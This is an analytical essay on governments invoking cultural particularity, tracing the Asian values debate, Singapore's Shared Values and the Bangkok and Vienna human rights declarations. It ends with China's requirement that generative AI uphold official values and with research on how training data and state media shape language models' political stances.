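# State appeals to cultural particularity, from the Asian values debate to mandated AI values

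## What a state claims when it appeals to its culture

An appeal to cultural particularity is the argument that a society's culture justifies a standard different from one that others present as universal. Governments have long made this argument about human rights, and some now make it about artificial intelligence. In 1993 ministers from Asian states met in Bangkok to prepare for the United Nations' World Conference on Human Rights and adopted the *Final Declaration of the Regional Meeting for Asia* (1993), known as the Bangkok Declaration. In paragraph 8 they granted that human rights are universal but asked the world to bear in mind "the significance of national and regional particularities". Article 4(1) of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires companies that offer chatbots and similar services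 to the public to "Uphold the Core Socialist Values", the Chinese Communist Party's official list of twelve values.

These texts have very different purposes. The ministers in Bangkok were addressing other governments and set no rule about what anyone could say. Article 4(1) is a value mandate, meaning a legal or administrative requirement that an AI system's output conform to values named by a government. It contains no argument from culture. Whether such an argument lies behind it still has to be established, and the resemblance between the two texts is not evidence that the earlier one led to the later.

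### Universalism, relativism and pluralism

Universalism about human rights is the view that people have the same rights simply because they are human, wherever they live and whatever group they belong to. Bennoune (2018), then the UN's Special Rapporteur (an independent expert) on cultural rights, defined it roughly this way in *Universality, cultural diversity and cultural rights*, adding that universality concerns dignity and does not require people to live alike. A universalist can accept different marriage customs or manners and still insist that no custom justifies torture.

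The founding text of this view is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted on 10 December 1948, according to the United Nations' *Fact Sheet No.2 (Rev.1), The International Bill of Human Rights*. The Declaration is not a treaty and does not directly bind states, though the Australian Human Rights Commission reports an argument that states have invoked it so often that it has become binding customary law. The Assembly first wanted a single binding covenant, then in 1952 asked for two. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights covers rights such as freedom of conscience and freedom from torture, and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights covers areas such as work, health and education. Both opened for signature in 1966 and entered into force in 1976, according to the Australian Human Rights Commission. The split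 allowed a lasting dispute over which rights get attention, and the ministers at Bangkok complained that international human rights mechanisms dealt mainly with one category.

Cultural relativism is harder to define, because people use the phrase for several ideas without separating them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004), revised in June 2026, distinguishes these ideas. Descriptive relativism is the factual thesis that societies disagree deeply about morality and that their disagreements matter much more than their agreements. Metaethical relativism holds that moral judgements are true or false only relative to something such as a society's traditions, so "polygamy is wrong" may be true relative to one society's traditions and false relative to another's. Normative relativism, as Wong (1998) calls it in *Moral relativism*, is the practical thesis that it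 is wrong to judge or interfere with the moral practices of people who have adopted a different morality.

Governments that appeal to culture usually want the practical thesis, because it rules out outside interference. But most philosophers think it does not follow from the other two. If moral truths hold only relative to a group, then "do not interfere" also holds only relative to groups that accept it, and a society with a strong tradition of interfering in others' affairs would be right to do so by its own standards.

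Still, relativism deserves to be taken seriously, and it did not originate with dictators. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American Anthropological Association declared in 1947, while the UN was debating universal rights, that values hold only relative to a culture and that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's. The course notes in Pomona College's *Relativism and Tolerance* (2019) attribute this to a worry that colonial powers would use a declaration of rights as a pretext for staying in charge. Many of the peoples the anthropologists had in mind had no state of their own, so the argument can be used for different things when it comes from a government with police and courts.

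Pluralism about values is a third position, which people often mistake for relativism. Its best-known defender was the British philosopher Isaiah Berlin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, Berlin held that there are many genuine values, that they conflict, and that no common measure or fixed ranking settles every conflict. Liberty can clash with public order, and mercy with justice. A society can therefore give up some liberty for more order without misunderstanding either value.

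Berlin's view gives less support than it first appears to a government that ranks order first. He thought that people from different cultures can understand each other's values and share a core of them, so values were not mere preferences, like how one takes coffee. He conceded that only a small minority of people had historically upheld liberty as an ideal, but maintained that it was a genuine value for everybody. Critics have doubted whether this position is stable, because if some values cannot be compared at all, choosing between them looks arbitrary and the position differs less from relativism in practice. Berlin's writings can be read that way.

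A person can accept all of this and still reject how a government uses it. Berlin used pluralism to argue against restricting liberty in order to impose the "right" answer by force. The political theorist Steven Lukes holds that values conflict within cultures as well as between them, so an appeal to custom cannot resolve those conflicts. A government that demands respect for its difference abroad but penalises departures from a single published list of values at home applies pluralism to relations between states but not to its own citizens.

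Its defenders reply that every state settles conflicts of values by law. A libel law puts reputation above free speech in certain cases, and hardly anyone thinks this makes the legislature an enemy of pluralism. That seems right, so the pluralist's complaint has to be narrower. It applies when a government settles a conflict and also stops people from arguing that it did so badly. One might object that this condition already assumes liberalism. The philosopher John Gray would make this objection, since he argues that pluralism is true and that it undermines liberalism along with its rivals' certainties. The dispute remains open, but even on Gray's view, the existence of many legitimate ways to live does not by itself show that a government may choose one for everybody under it.

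### Three claims in one appeal

That gap is a reason to separate the appeal into three claims. The *claim of difference* is the factual claim that people in this society hold different values. The *claim of justification* is the moral claim that this difference makes a different standard right. The *claim of authority* is the political claim that the government may say what the society's values are and enforce them.

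A father might tell his new son-in-law, "In this family we don't talk about money at the table." The claim of difference may well be true, since everyone in the family finds such talk vulgar, while the son-in-law grew up in a house where people compared salaries at dinner. But if the father manages the grandmother's savings and the money has gone missing, the family's reticence does not make silence right. The claim of justification is then false even though the claim of difference is true.

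If no savings are missing and nothing important depends on discussing money, good manners do require the son-in-law to follow the custom. But that does not mean the father alone gets to say what the custom is, or that he may send people away from the table for breaking it. The grandmother might remember that the family talked about money all the time until he took over the accounts. In this case the claim of justification can be true while the claim of authority is false.

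The claims need different kinds of evidence. Surveys and observation of behaviour can test the claim of difference, but the results need careful interpretation. Wong points out that societies with the same basic values may apply them differently because their conditions vary. Two towns that care equally about safety may disagree about a curfew if only one of them has a crime problem. Relativists answer that different conditions do not explain some disagreements, such as those over eating animals or the moral status of the foetus. No survey can establish the claim of justification, because a majority can favour something unjust. The claim of authority depends on how the spokesman got the job and on whether the people he speaks for can contradict him. Bennoune stresses that there is diversity within groups as well as between them, and notes that women, minorities and freethinkers have suffered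 abuse inside their own communities. An official account of what "we" believe is most likely to omit these people.

When a government enforces its version of the culture, it also spoils some of the evidence that would show whether that version was accurate. Similarly, a father who sends away everyone who mentions money can truthfully report that nobody in his house talks about it. This problem matters a good deal for AI, because language models learn from what people have been able to publish.

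### How a language model comes to express values

Developers build a large language model, the program behind a chatbot, in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and picks up patterns of opinion along with grammar and facts. In post-training, the developers give it examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then train it towards answers that score better than others (preference optimisation). A company can also add filters to the finished model, which are separate software that checks questions or answers and blocks some of them. A refusal is an explicit statement that the model will not answer or help. The model may have learned to refuse in post-training, or a filter may replace its answer with a stock sentence. The Chinese central government's measures impose duties ranging from the handling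 of training data to the halting of illegal output.

A program's "value" is shorthand for a lean in its answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ask a model a set of value-laden questions about a topic such as immigration, estimate the probability that each answer is supportive, opposed or neutral, and average the results for each stance. They define the model's value on the topic as these three averages.

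The researchers then tracked how the averages changed during post-training, using 550 questions on 11 topics and models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-3 families. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change, and most of it came early. When they trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its average probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and came close to its peak within the first tenth of the training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, hardly became more neutral but grew more supportive of immigration, by 0.15. Preference optimisation changed little afterwards, because the preferred and rejected answers in the standard data sets express much the same values. It could also shift the model's values when the researchers used pairs built to differ in values.

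In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) attribute more influence to pre-training. They classified samples of the mostly English data used to train three open models and compared the stances in the data with those of the models on eight policy issues. The correlation was 0.88, and it was already present in most of the models before post-training. Correlation is weaker evidence than the controlled training runs of Bhatia and colleagues, but the findings are compatible because Bhatia's team did not study pre-training. The pre-training data plausibly give a model its initial stances, which a fairly small set of examples can then shift.

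Copying a population's opinions into a model is difficult even for a developer with no agenda. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built training sets in which the first group's answers made up from 0 to 100 per cent of the total, in steps of 10. They then counted the questions on which the trained model's answer matched each group's, *n*₁ and *n*₂, and computed an agreement score, *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂). A model that faithfully copied a set with 70 per cent Democratic answers would score 0.7. On questions covered in training, the models generally matched the larger group more often than its share of the examples warranted. The effect largely disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The groups were American,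 so extending the result to national cultures is a guess, but a model trained on an honest sample of a country's opinions could underrepresent its minorities even if no official asked for that.

Governments can also influence a model without regulating it. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, searched CulturaX, an open collection of training text, for material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, or 1.64 per cent, and the share reached 24 per cent among some documents that mention political leaders or institutions. The researchers then gave an open model, Llama-2-13b, additional pre-training on such text. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons when prompted in Chinese.

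The researchers also compared answers across 37 countries and found that, where the media were less free, commercial models were more favourable to the government in the country's own language. This is a correlation, and on its own it could reflect real public support for those governments. The training experiment makes that explanation less convincing, because the answers changed when the researchers changed the text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identifies state media from 136 countries in pre-training data, so China is not the only possible source of such influence.

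An appeal to culture may represent a people, or it may protect a government from what an AI might say. A model's answers alone cannot show which. Suppose a chatbot, asked in a country's language, replies that social order matters more than a free press. Perhaps most people there think so. Perhaps the state's newspapers have repeated it for decades and the model absorbed it, or a regulator required the developer to train it in. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes between biases that a model inherits from its society and restrictions that a government mandates and companies carry out, and calls only the latter "censorship". The distinction is sound, but applying it takes other evidence. A model's region of origin affects its training data, its languages and the moderation of its output all at once, and *Large language models reflect the ideology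 of their creators* concedes that these influences are hard to disentangle in a system whose workings outsiders cannot inspect.

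## The Asian values argument as its defenders made it

The governments that appealed to "Asian values" in the 1990s explained their reasons publicly and at length. They used the phrase to mean order, family, community before individual, and consensus, which they contrasted with Western liberalism. The most persistent defenders were Singaporeans, whom critics called the "Singapore School". *Asia's Fate*, in The National Interest, applies the name to Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister until 1990, and the diplomats Bilahari Kausikan and Kishore Mahbubani. Kausikan's essay "Asia's Different Standard" appeared in the American magazine *Foreign Policy* in 1993. Mahathir Mohamad, the prime minister of Malaysia, made a more combative case, and the Chinese government had already published its own in 1991.

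People usually refer to all this as one argument. There were at least four, and they depend on different things being true.

### Community before the individual

Lee set out his view in Fareed Zakaria's *Culture Is Destiny*, an interview that the magazine *Foreign Affairs* published in 1994. Eastern societies, he said, believe that the individual "exists in the context of his family", and that the family belongs to a wider circle of relatives, friends and society. He cited a Chinese aphorism that begins with cultivating yourself, goes on to looking after your family and then your country, and ends with peace under heaven. His argument runs roughly as follows:

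1. People in East Asian societies see the individual as part of a family and a wider community.
2. A society's institutions should fit the way its members see themselves.
3. So East Asian institutions may give family and community more weight against individual choice than Western ones do.

The first premise is about difference and the second is about justification. Neither gives a government authority to say what the community wants. Lee aimed the argument mostly at the welfare state. He thought Western governments had taken over work that families do better and had encouraged single motherhood in doing so. Many American conservatives would agree, and these criticisms have no bearing on whether a newspaper may criticise a minister. Lee came closest to a political conclusion when he said that Singapore would do better to give two votes to every man over 40 with a family, because such a man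 votes for his children too. He called this a personal conviction and said Singapore had not found it necessary, so he was not reporting what Singaporeans wanted.

He also claimed differences beyond culture, telling Zakaria that groups separated for thousands of years differ in their "neurological development" and giving Native Americans and East Asians as his example. He cited no study in the interview. The argument from family does not depend on this claim and is stronger without it.

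### Order as a condition of liberty

Lee also held that freedom can exist only in an ordered state, and he used drug control as an example. He said that in Singapore a policeman or customs officer could require anyone behaving suspiciously to take a urine test, and anyone who failed went straight into treatment. In America, he said, the same test would count as an invasion of the individual's rights.

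1. People can enjoy their freedoms only where there is order.
2. Some individual rights, strictly applied, allow a few people to destroy that order.
3. So limiting those rights can leave people freer overall.

This argument is not specifically Asian. Thomas Hobbes made a similar one in seventeenth-century England, and Lee applied it to the United States. When Zakaria asked what he would do in the Americans' place, he began with order. If the argument is right, it also holds in Florida. Culture makes only a slight difference, because people who mind a urine test less also lose less by having to take one.

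The argument depends on a claim of authority, because someone has to decide when order is in danger, and a government has an obvious interest in counting its critics among the dangers. Lee noted with approval that the American armed forces had adopted drug tests and that recruits agree to them when they enlist, but a pedestrian in Singapore has made no such agreement.

### Subsistence first

China's white paper on human rights came out in November 1991, after two years of foreign criticism over the killings around Tiananmen Square. According to GPPi's *China's White Paper on Human Rights* (2016), from a Berlin think tank, it was the first official document of the People's Republic to recognise the concept of human rights explicitly. Its drafters devoted the first chapter of the Information Office of the State Council's *Human Rights in China* (1991) to the right to subsistence, which they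 called the foremost human right. The argument that people usually take from it is this:

1. People without food and clothing cannot make use of their other rights.
2. A poor country can provide these things only if it is independent and stable, and some civil liberties would put that at risk.
3. So a poor country may secure subsistence first and restrict those liberties in the meantime.

The drafters themselves were more guarded. They tied subsistence to national independence and state sovereignty, but they did not concede that political rights had to wait. In the title of their second chapter, they asserted that the Chinese people "have gained extensive political rights." American officials complained in the US State Department's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices for 1991* that Beijing was invoking "special Chinese conditions" to reject widely accepted rights and wanted economic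 development to be the main measure of its progress.

This argument rests on poverty, so it doesn't depend on any difference in values. Two countries with identical values could reach different conclusions because one of them is poor. The argument also no longer applies once a country gets rich. Lee could hardly have used it in 1994, when, as Zakaria pointed out, Singapore's income per head was already higher than Britain's. In *An East Asian Approach to Human Rights*, Kausikan (1996) rejected the crude version outright. He agreed that it is meaningless to talk of many rights amid abject misery, but said that poverty cannot justify murder or torture. The argument is weakest in its second premise, because it is easy to see why hungry people need food before newspapers, but much harder to see how closing newspapers gets them food.

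### Double standards

Mahathir spoke more about who was lecturing Asians than about what Asians believed. In *Opening Statement*, he told other Southeast Asian leaders before the first Asia-Europe Meeting, "We have heard enough from the Europeans about democracy and human rights," and complained of threatened trade sanctions and lectures about forests. In *Keynote Address*, another speech to the same regional association, he called the pledge to protect human rights across borders empty, because he had seen so many countries abandoned as soon as they were in trouble. Lee made a similar argument. He said Americans thought a urine test violated the individual, yet nobody minded when their army seized the president of Panama and jailed him in Florida.

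1. Western governments once ruled much of Asia, and they still apply human rights standards when it suits them.
2. A government that applies a standard only when it suits has no standing to impose it on others.
3. So Asian governments need not accept correction from the West.

Much of the first premise is true. But the conclusion is about who may correct a government, and it leaves open whether the government has done anything that needs correcting. Critics may be hypocrites and still be right that a government is violating rights. When Mahathir called for a redefinition of human rights, Malaysia's opposition leader, Lim Kit Siang, granted the West's hypocrisy but refused to accept it as an excuse for violations in Malaysia (Lim 1994, *Call for redefinition of human rights*).

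Mahathir did not reject democracy either. In a lecture after he left office, he said it was still the best form of government but did not guarantee good leaders, according to Singapore Management University's *Asian Leadership* (2004). His argument does not require Asians to have different values, but it does require part of the claim of authority, namely that the national government becomes the judge once the West has disqualified itself. Lim, a Malaysian, disputed that part of the claim.

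### What the defenders disagreed about

Lee told Zakaria that there was no Asian model "as such". By East Asians he meant Koreans, Japanese, Chinese and Vietnamese, which excludes Mahathir's Malaysia. He admired Americans' openness in argument and the accountability of their officials, and was glad that America had "none of the secrecy and terror" of communist government, a view no official in Beijing could have publicly endorsed. Kim Dae Jung, in *Is Culture Destiny?*, took Lee to mean that Western-style democracy did not suit East Asia, though he acknowledged that Lee never quite said so.

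The deeper disagreement was about where culture resides. For Lee it lived in families and outlasted every regime: "Governments will come, governments will go, but this endures." The Chinese white paper made state sovereignty a condition of the people's survival, so on its account an attack on the state's independence threatens the foremost right of everyone in it. Lee did defend strong central rule in China, but as a way to hold a large country together, which had little to do with Confucian family life. He told Zakaria that China was vast and disparate, and in 2005 he told TIME, in *Lee Kuan Yew Reflects*, that its leaders had learned from history that the country falls apart when the centre loses power.

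Kausikan rejected a strict view of sovereignty. He accepted that a state's treatment of its citizens was no longer for that state alone to determine, and asked foreigners to concern themselves only with gross violations. In *1990s 'Asian values' advocate Bilahari explains the real reason*, Kausikan (2014) recalled that the Clinton administration had seemed ready to build its China policy around democracy and human rights, and that a quarrel between Washington and Beijing would have unsettled the whole region. He said Singapore joined the debate to buy time and to give the Americans a broader target than China. His arguments may still be sound, but their prominence in 1993 is poor evidence of what ordinary Singaporeans cared about.

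### Singapore writes its values down

By then Singapore had an official list of values. In October 1988 Goh Chok Tong, the deputy prime minister, told the youth wing of the ruling People's Action Party that Western influence was moving Singaporeans from communitarianism to individualism, and that this would damage cohesion and growth. According to Singapore's National Library Board, he proposed a "national ideology" to stop the drift. President Wee Kim Wee presented four values to parliament in January 1989. A committee under the trade minister Lee Hsien Loong, Lee Kuan Yew's son, developed them into five, which the government published in the Prime Minister's Office's *White Paper on Shared Values* (1991). According to the catalogue entry for the National Archives of Singapore's *Our Shared Values*, officials at some point changed the name from "National Ideology" to "Shared Values".

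Parliament debated the white paper for two days and changed two of the five:

| As the government proposed it | As parliament passed it on 15 January 1991 |
|---|---|
| Nation before community and society above self | Same |
| Family as the basic unit of society | Same |
| Regard and community support for the individual | Community support and respect for the individual |
| Consensus instead of contention | Consensus not conflict |
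| Racial and religious harmony | Same |

Some members of parliament had worried that the list would stifle individuals, and others that the word "contention" implied suppressing debate. The government conceded both points. These concessions matter somewhat, although they were about wording and the ruling party dominated that parliament.

Most Singaporeans are of Chinese descent, with Malay and Indian minorities, so a list that resembled Confucian ethics was bound to look like the majority's list. Lee Hsien Loong denied in 1989 that the list was Confucianism by another name and said its values were compatible with Singapore's major cultures. Hinduism Today's *Singapore Seeks To Define its Religious Future* (1989) reported the denial and added in brackets that "society above self" is a particularly Confucian ideal. The committee asked ethnic and religious groups for their views and required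 each value to be compatible with their beliefs.

But Lee Hsien Loong also thought that many Confucian ideals remained relevant to Singapore, including "government by honorable men", who have a duty to do right and enjoy the people's trust (Taipei Times, 2013). This ideal is not among the five values, though a citizen who held all five could easily accept it. Tan (2012), in *'Our Shared Values' in Singapore*, objects from a Confucian perspective that the white paper's drafters treated individual rights and interests as opposed to the nation's.

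The first value stands out from the rest. Wee's 1989 list had only "placing society above self", and the white paper added "nation before community" in front of it. "Community" here covers groups such as the country's races and religions, and the government explained that none of them should pursue its own interests at the nation's expense. That may be wise in a small country with a history of race riots, but it differs from putting community before the individual because it also puts the nation before minorities. In his interview, by contrast, Lee Kuan Yew described the family and the clan as the raft that people cling to when states collapse.

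The committee left out democracy and meritocracy on the grounds that the list concerned the individual's relation to society and that the national flag already symbolised some political values. The resulting list covers what Singaporeans owe one another and the nation, with very little about what the government owes them. The main exception is the third value, which the drafters explained by saying that individual rights should not be "lightly encroached upon".

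People suggested writing the values into law, the constitution, the national pledge or a song, or casting them as a monument. The government chose to teach them in schools, mainly through lessons in civics and moral education. Parliament did not make the list enforceable, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Singapore Sets Values as Moral Anchor*. A Singaporean could say that the self came before society without breaking any rule in the white paper, so the list was not a value mandate like the one China now imposes on chatbots.

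Goh's reason for wanting a list is awkward for the claim of difference, because it implies that Singaporeans were not secure in these values. A defender can reply that values may deserve protection because they are fading, as a dying language does. That is fair, but the list then records what the government wanted people to value, and it needs a better justification than "this is who we are". L. C. Sebastian traces much of the intellectual basis for Singapore's promotion of Asian values abroad to this domestic debate, so a list meant to correct Singaporeans also helped shape how Asians were described to foreigners.

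### The case at its strongest

Kausikan's 1996 article contains the most defensible version of the argument, largely because he concedes so much. He says that culture does not excuse murder or torture, that no traditional culture survives in pure form, and that some of the people who invoke cultural difference are gross violators of human rights. But he maintains that the core of truly universal rights is small, and that even Western democracies disagree about rights outside it. Many European countries have a state church and the United States does not, yet nobody concludes that Europeans lack freedom of religion. Several European countries also have stricter laws on libel, contempt of court and official secrets than the United States. He argues that Singapore may differ from Western democracies just as they differ among themselves.

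He also argues that Singaporeans should choose their own laws because they live with the consequences. If foreigners compelled Singapore to allow racist speech and to abolish caning and the death penalty, and racial tension and organised crime followed, no Western critic would offer Singaporeans decades of financial support. He adds that if enough Singaporeans disagree with the government, they can vote it out.

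Much of this argument seems right. It needs only a modest claim of cultural difference, and it derives the government's authority from elections rather than ancestral custom. It is therefore no use to Beijing, where voters cannot remove the Communist Party.

Kausikan's own example raises a problem for his argument. In October 1994 Christopher Lingle, an American who worked at a university in Singapore, wrote in the *International Herald Tribune* about "intolerant regimes in the region" that relied on "a compliant judiciary to bankrupt opposition politicians". The words Kausikan quotes do not name a country. The police questioned Lingle twice, and a court convicted him and the newspaper of contempt and fined them. Kausikan replies that Singapore, like other countries, limits speech, and that it took its contempt law from Britain. The law's British origin does not weaken his version of the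 argument, which allows a country to borrow its rules from anywhere. But Lingle was writing about whether courts were ruining the politicians voters would need if they wanted a different government. If elections are what entitle the government to speak for Singaporeans, it should be least willing to punish that kind of criticism.

### What the crash of 1997 settled

Defenders also argued from economic growth, and for a time this was their most persuasive argument. They said that East Asian economies had grown faster than almost any others because of the region's values, so outsiders should leave its political arrangements alone. Lee credited Singapore's rise partly to thrift, hard work, filial piety and respect for learning, and he thought the World Bank had given culture too little weight in its study of the region's success. Zakaria was sceptical even then, because East Asia had been just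 as Confucian during four centuries of stagnation, which scholars such as Max Weber had blamed on Confucianism.

In July 1997 Thailand stopped defending its currency, and financial panic spread to Indonesia, Malaysia and South Korea. Thompson (2004), in *Pacific Asia after 'Asian values'*, concludes that the crisis discredited the international discussion of Asian values and that talk of "good governance" replaced it. According to the Carnegie Council's *The "Singapore School" of Asian Values* (2016), the critics who were glad to see the Asian values argument go included Asians who were tired of their own elites' claims.

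Critics who took the 1997 financial crisis as a refutation of Asian values were a little hasty. A crash after three decades of growth is no better a test of Confucianism than the growth had been. The crisis deprived the defenders of a proof that had never been sound, but they had little ground to object because they had boasted of that proof in the good years.

The other arguments do not depend on growth rates. If freedom requires order, it requires order in a recession too, and Lee had said that family ties matter most in the ultimate crisis, when government cannot provide. In 1999 Mahathir was still complaining that the West insisted on free movement for capital while objecting to free movement for poor people, as quoted in The Globalist's *Why the West Sucks* (2000).

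Singapore kept its Shared Values, and four of the six core values in its 2007 school syllabus came from them, according to the National Library Board. In 2012 a member of parliament asked whether the Shared Values were still relevant. In the reply, published by MCCY as *The relevance of our shared values*, the acting minister for culture, Lawrence Wong, said the aim had been to anchor Singaporean identity in a varied heritage and in the attitudes that had helped the country "to survive and succeed as a nation". Economic success was apparently still part of the case for the values fifteen years after the crash.

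## From Bangkok to Vienna: how a claim about culture became a claim about sovereignty

Lee, Kausikan and Mahathir each spoke for himself or for one country. In the spring of 1993 Asian governments had to agree on a common text, and the one they adopted contains little about culture and a good deal about the right of states to be free from outside interference.

### Who met, and why

The United Nations had called a World Conference on Human Rights, the first in 25 years, for June 1993 in Vienna. Walsh recalls in *The road to Vienna went through Bangkok* that the socialist bloc had recognised mainly economic and social rights and the West had put civil and political rights first, so the end of the Cold War was seen as a chance to agree on both. Governments prepared at regional meetings in Tunis, San José and Bangkok. According to a United Nations preparatory paper, these meetings had to consider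 the issues "from the perspective of their region", so governments were not being defiant when they offered a regional viewpoint.

The Asian meeting ran from 29 March to 2 April. *Report on the Bangkok Preparatory Meetings* (Walsh, 1993) lists 34 governments that took part. *Talks on rights challenge West* (Whitaker, 1993) reported 49 countries, but that is the number of states in the whole Asia-Pacific region. The 34 ranged from Cyprus and Syria to Samoa and Kiribati, and included communist Laos, several Gulf monarchies and democratic Japan. Iran chaired the drafting committee. The East Asians Lee had in mind were a small minority of the participants, and nobody could plausibly say that the 34 shared a culture.

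Many of them did share an unease about outside pressure. Chuan Leekpai, the Thai prime minister, opened the meeting by warning that rights cannot be "imposed from the outside". According to Amnesty International figures that Walsh cites, more than half of the region's states had not ratified either of the two covenants or the convention against torture. Outside pressure mattered because foreign criticism and conditions on aid were among the few ways left to influence such a government.

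### Thirty paragraphs, one about culture

The Bangkok Declaration, Asia's contribution to the World Conference on Human Rights, has thirty numbered paragraphs, and only the eighth treats culture as a reason to look at human rights differently. The preamble mentions Asia's "diverse and rich cultures" and objects to "the imposition of incompatible values", but it does not name the values. The declaration does not mention the family or filial piety. It uses "community" to mean the international community, and the "consensus" it calls for is between governments. A reader who knew only this document could not work out what Asian values were supposed to be.

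The Bangkok Declaration affirms that human rights are universal, though people often report that it denied this. According to Green Left's *Human rights*, the conference asserted a culturally specific "Asian" concept of rights. Some delegations did argue for something close to that. Singapore wanted a balance between "the ideal of universality and the reality of diversity", and Malaysia wanted one between the rights of individuals and those of communities. But in the text they adopted, governments reaffirmed the principles of the Universal Declaration (paragraph 1), stated that "no violation of human rights can be justified" (paragraph 7) and called rights "universal in nature" (paragraph 8). They also called for an end to all forms of discrimination against women (paragraph 22), without the exception for custom that one might have expected.

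Walsh, who attended the meeting for an Australian council of aid agencies, thought these assurances worth little. He pointed out that paragraph 7 puts "universality" beside "non-selectivity" and a complaint about double standards, which makes the word a retort to critics. He was right about paragraph 7, where the drafters were mostly asking the West to judge everyone alike. But paragraph 8 calls the rights themselves universal.

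Paragraph 8 calls human rights universal, but then says governments must consider them within "a dynamic and evolving process of international norm-setting", with national and regional particularities and historical, cultural and religious backgrounds in mind. This wording lets a government say that any norm it has broken is still evolving, and so not yet settled. *Contestation in Vienna* (Samuel 1993), a Sri Lankan activist's article on the negotiations, opens by quoting the opposite view, that the standards already apply to everyone and cultures should evolve towards accepting them.

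### What the other paragraphs do

The declaration's practical force comes from its paragraphs on state authority. Suppose a government jails a newspaper editor for something she printed. Paragraph 9 gives states the primary responsibility for protecting rights and directs her to seek a remedy primarily through national mechanisms, which may well answer to the government that jailed her. Paragraph 24 lets that government decide what sort of human rights institution the country should have, and when. Paragraph 5 calls on other governments to respect non-interference and not to use human rights "as an instrument of political pressure", and paragraph 4 discourages them from making aid conditional on her release. None of these paragraphs depends on a claim about culture, so they would protect the government just as well if its people had exactly the same values as the Dutch.

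This is a claim of authority that rests on hardly any claim of difference. It is plainest in paragraph 6 of the Bangkok Declaration, which states that "all countries, large and small" have the right to determine their political systems. The paragraph does not explain how a country's people get a say in that choice. Chinese officials have since made similar claims of sovereignty over the internet and AI.

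Some of this is reasonable. Domestic courts are usually the quickest to remedy a wrong, the word "primarily" leaves room for other remedies, and activists at Bangkok agreed that the first line of defence is national. The case against aid conditions is also stronger than its critics allowed. Indonesia's delegation leader, S. Wiryono, said that such conditions presuppose that violations happen only in countries that receive aid. Thailand's ambassador in Geneva, Tej Bunnag, said they could serve protectionism, deepen debt and increase unemployment. A universalist could accept all of that, since sanctions may harm the poor while hardly affecting ministers.

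The argument therefore did not depend on culture, and the split between governments over aid also suggests this. Japan, then the world's largest donor, told the meeting twice that it would consider respect for basic rights when giving aid. It also rejected the view that expressing concern over grave violations amounts to interference, and it dissented from parts of the outcome. Walsh judged Thailand one of the more liberal delegations, yet it denounced aid conditions in some of the strongest language of the week. A government's position on this question seems to have depended more on whether its country gave or received aid than on what its people believed.

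The drafters were also selective about who may invoke a distinct identity. They called for international monitoring of rights under foreign occupation and demanded an immediate end to violations against the Palestinians. But in paragraph 13 they limited self-determination to peoples under colonial or foreign rule and warned against using it to undermine the territorial integrity of states. Walsh took this to exclude Tibet and East Timor. If a distinct culture entitles a people to resist outside standards, Tibetans have at least as good a claim against Beijing as Beijing has against Washington. Paragraph 11 does call for guaranteeing the rights of minorities, but it treats them as rights for the state to protect.

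Critics said much of this at once. Amnesty International's *Asian Governments Defensive on Human Rights* (1993), released during the meeting, warned that the declaration risked being a step backwards. Walsh called it a manifesto about states' rights, and non-governmental groups meeting in Bangkok issued a rival declaration. The most likely reason for the emphasis on sovereignty may be that all 34 governments had borders to defend but no common culture.

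### Vienna turns the sentence round

The world conference adopted the United Nations' *Vienna Declaration and Programme of Action* (1993) on 25 June. Paragraph 5 repeats Bangkok's list of particularities and backgrounds almost word for word, but moves it to the opening "while" clause. Under Bangkok's paragraph 8, while rights are universal, governments must consider them with particularities in mind. Under Vienna's paragraph 5, while governments must bear particularities in mind, they have a duty to protect all human rights, "regardless of their political, economic and cultural systems".

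The order matters because the second clause states the conclusion. A friend who says "It's raining, but I promised to come" is on her way, and reversing the clauses would turn the same two facts into an excuse. Under the Bangkok wording, a government accused of violating a right can answer that its critics have not considered the right against the country's background. Under the Vienna wording, the government still has a duty to protect the right even if that answer is true.

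A United Nations preparatory paper for the conference already contained the duty clause, along with a stricter demand that regional and national particularities should strengthen the universality of rights. The conference left that demand out of paragraph 5. The result looks like a compromise, in which the paragraph mentions particularities, as their supporters wanted, but its main clause states the duty.

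Under paragraph 5 of the Vienna Declaration, a government may still cite its culture when it decides how to protect a right, as in Kausikan's example of European state churches. Imprisoning people for leaving the church would not qualify, because it takes away their freedom of religion. Many real cases lie between these two, and the paragraph contains no test for telling a different way of protecting a right from a failure to protect it.

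The conference also changed the passages on sovereignty, and these changes may matter more. Paragraph 4 calls the protection of all human rights "a legitimate concern of the international community", which is close to what Japan had argued in Bangkok. Paragraph 10 keeps the right to development but does not accept a lack of development as a justification for curtailing rights, which rules out the crude version of "subsistence first". Bangkok gave *countries* the right to determine their political systems, whereas paragraph 8 bases democracy on "the freely expressed will of the people" to determine theirs. Even the protection of territorial integrity, in paragraph 2, now refers to states whose government represents "the whole people belonging to the territory without distinction of any kind". These passages raise the question of whether a government claiming authority speaks for the people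 it governs, which the Bangkok drafters had left out.

Bangkok's other concerns survived in part in the Vienna Declaration. Paragraph 36 recognises each state's right to choose the framework for its national human rights institutions, though it refers states to common principles on the status of those institutions. In paragraph 31, the conference calls on states to refrain from unilateral measures that breach international law, obstruct trade and impede human rights. The phrase "dynamic and evolving process" reappears in paragraph 26, where it describes progress in writing human rights treaties, which the conference urges every state to ratify.

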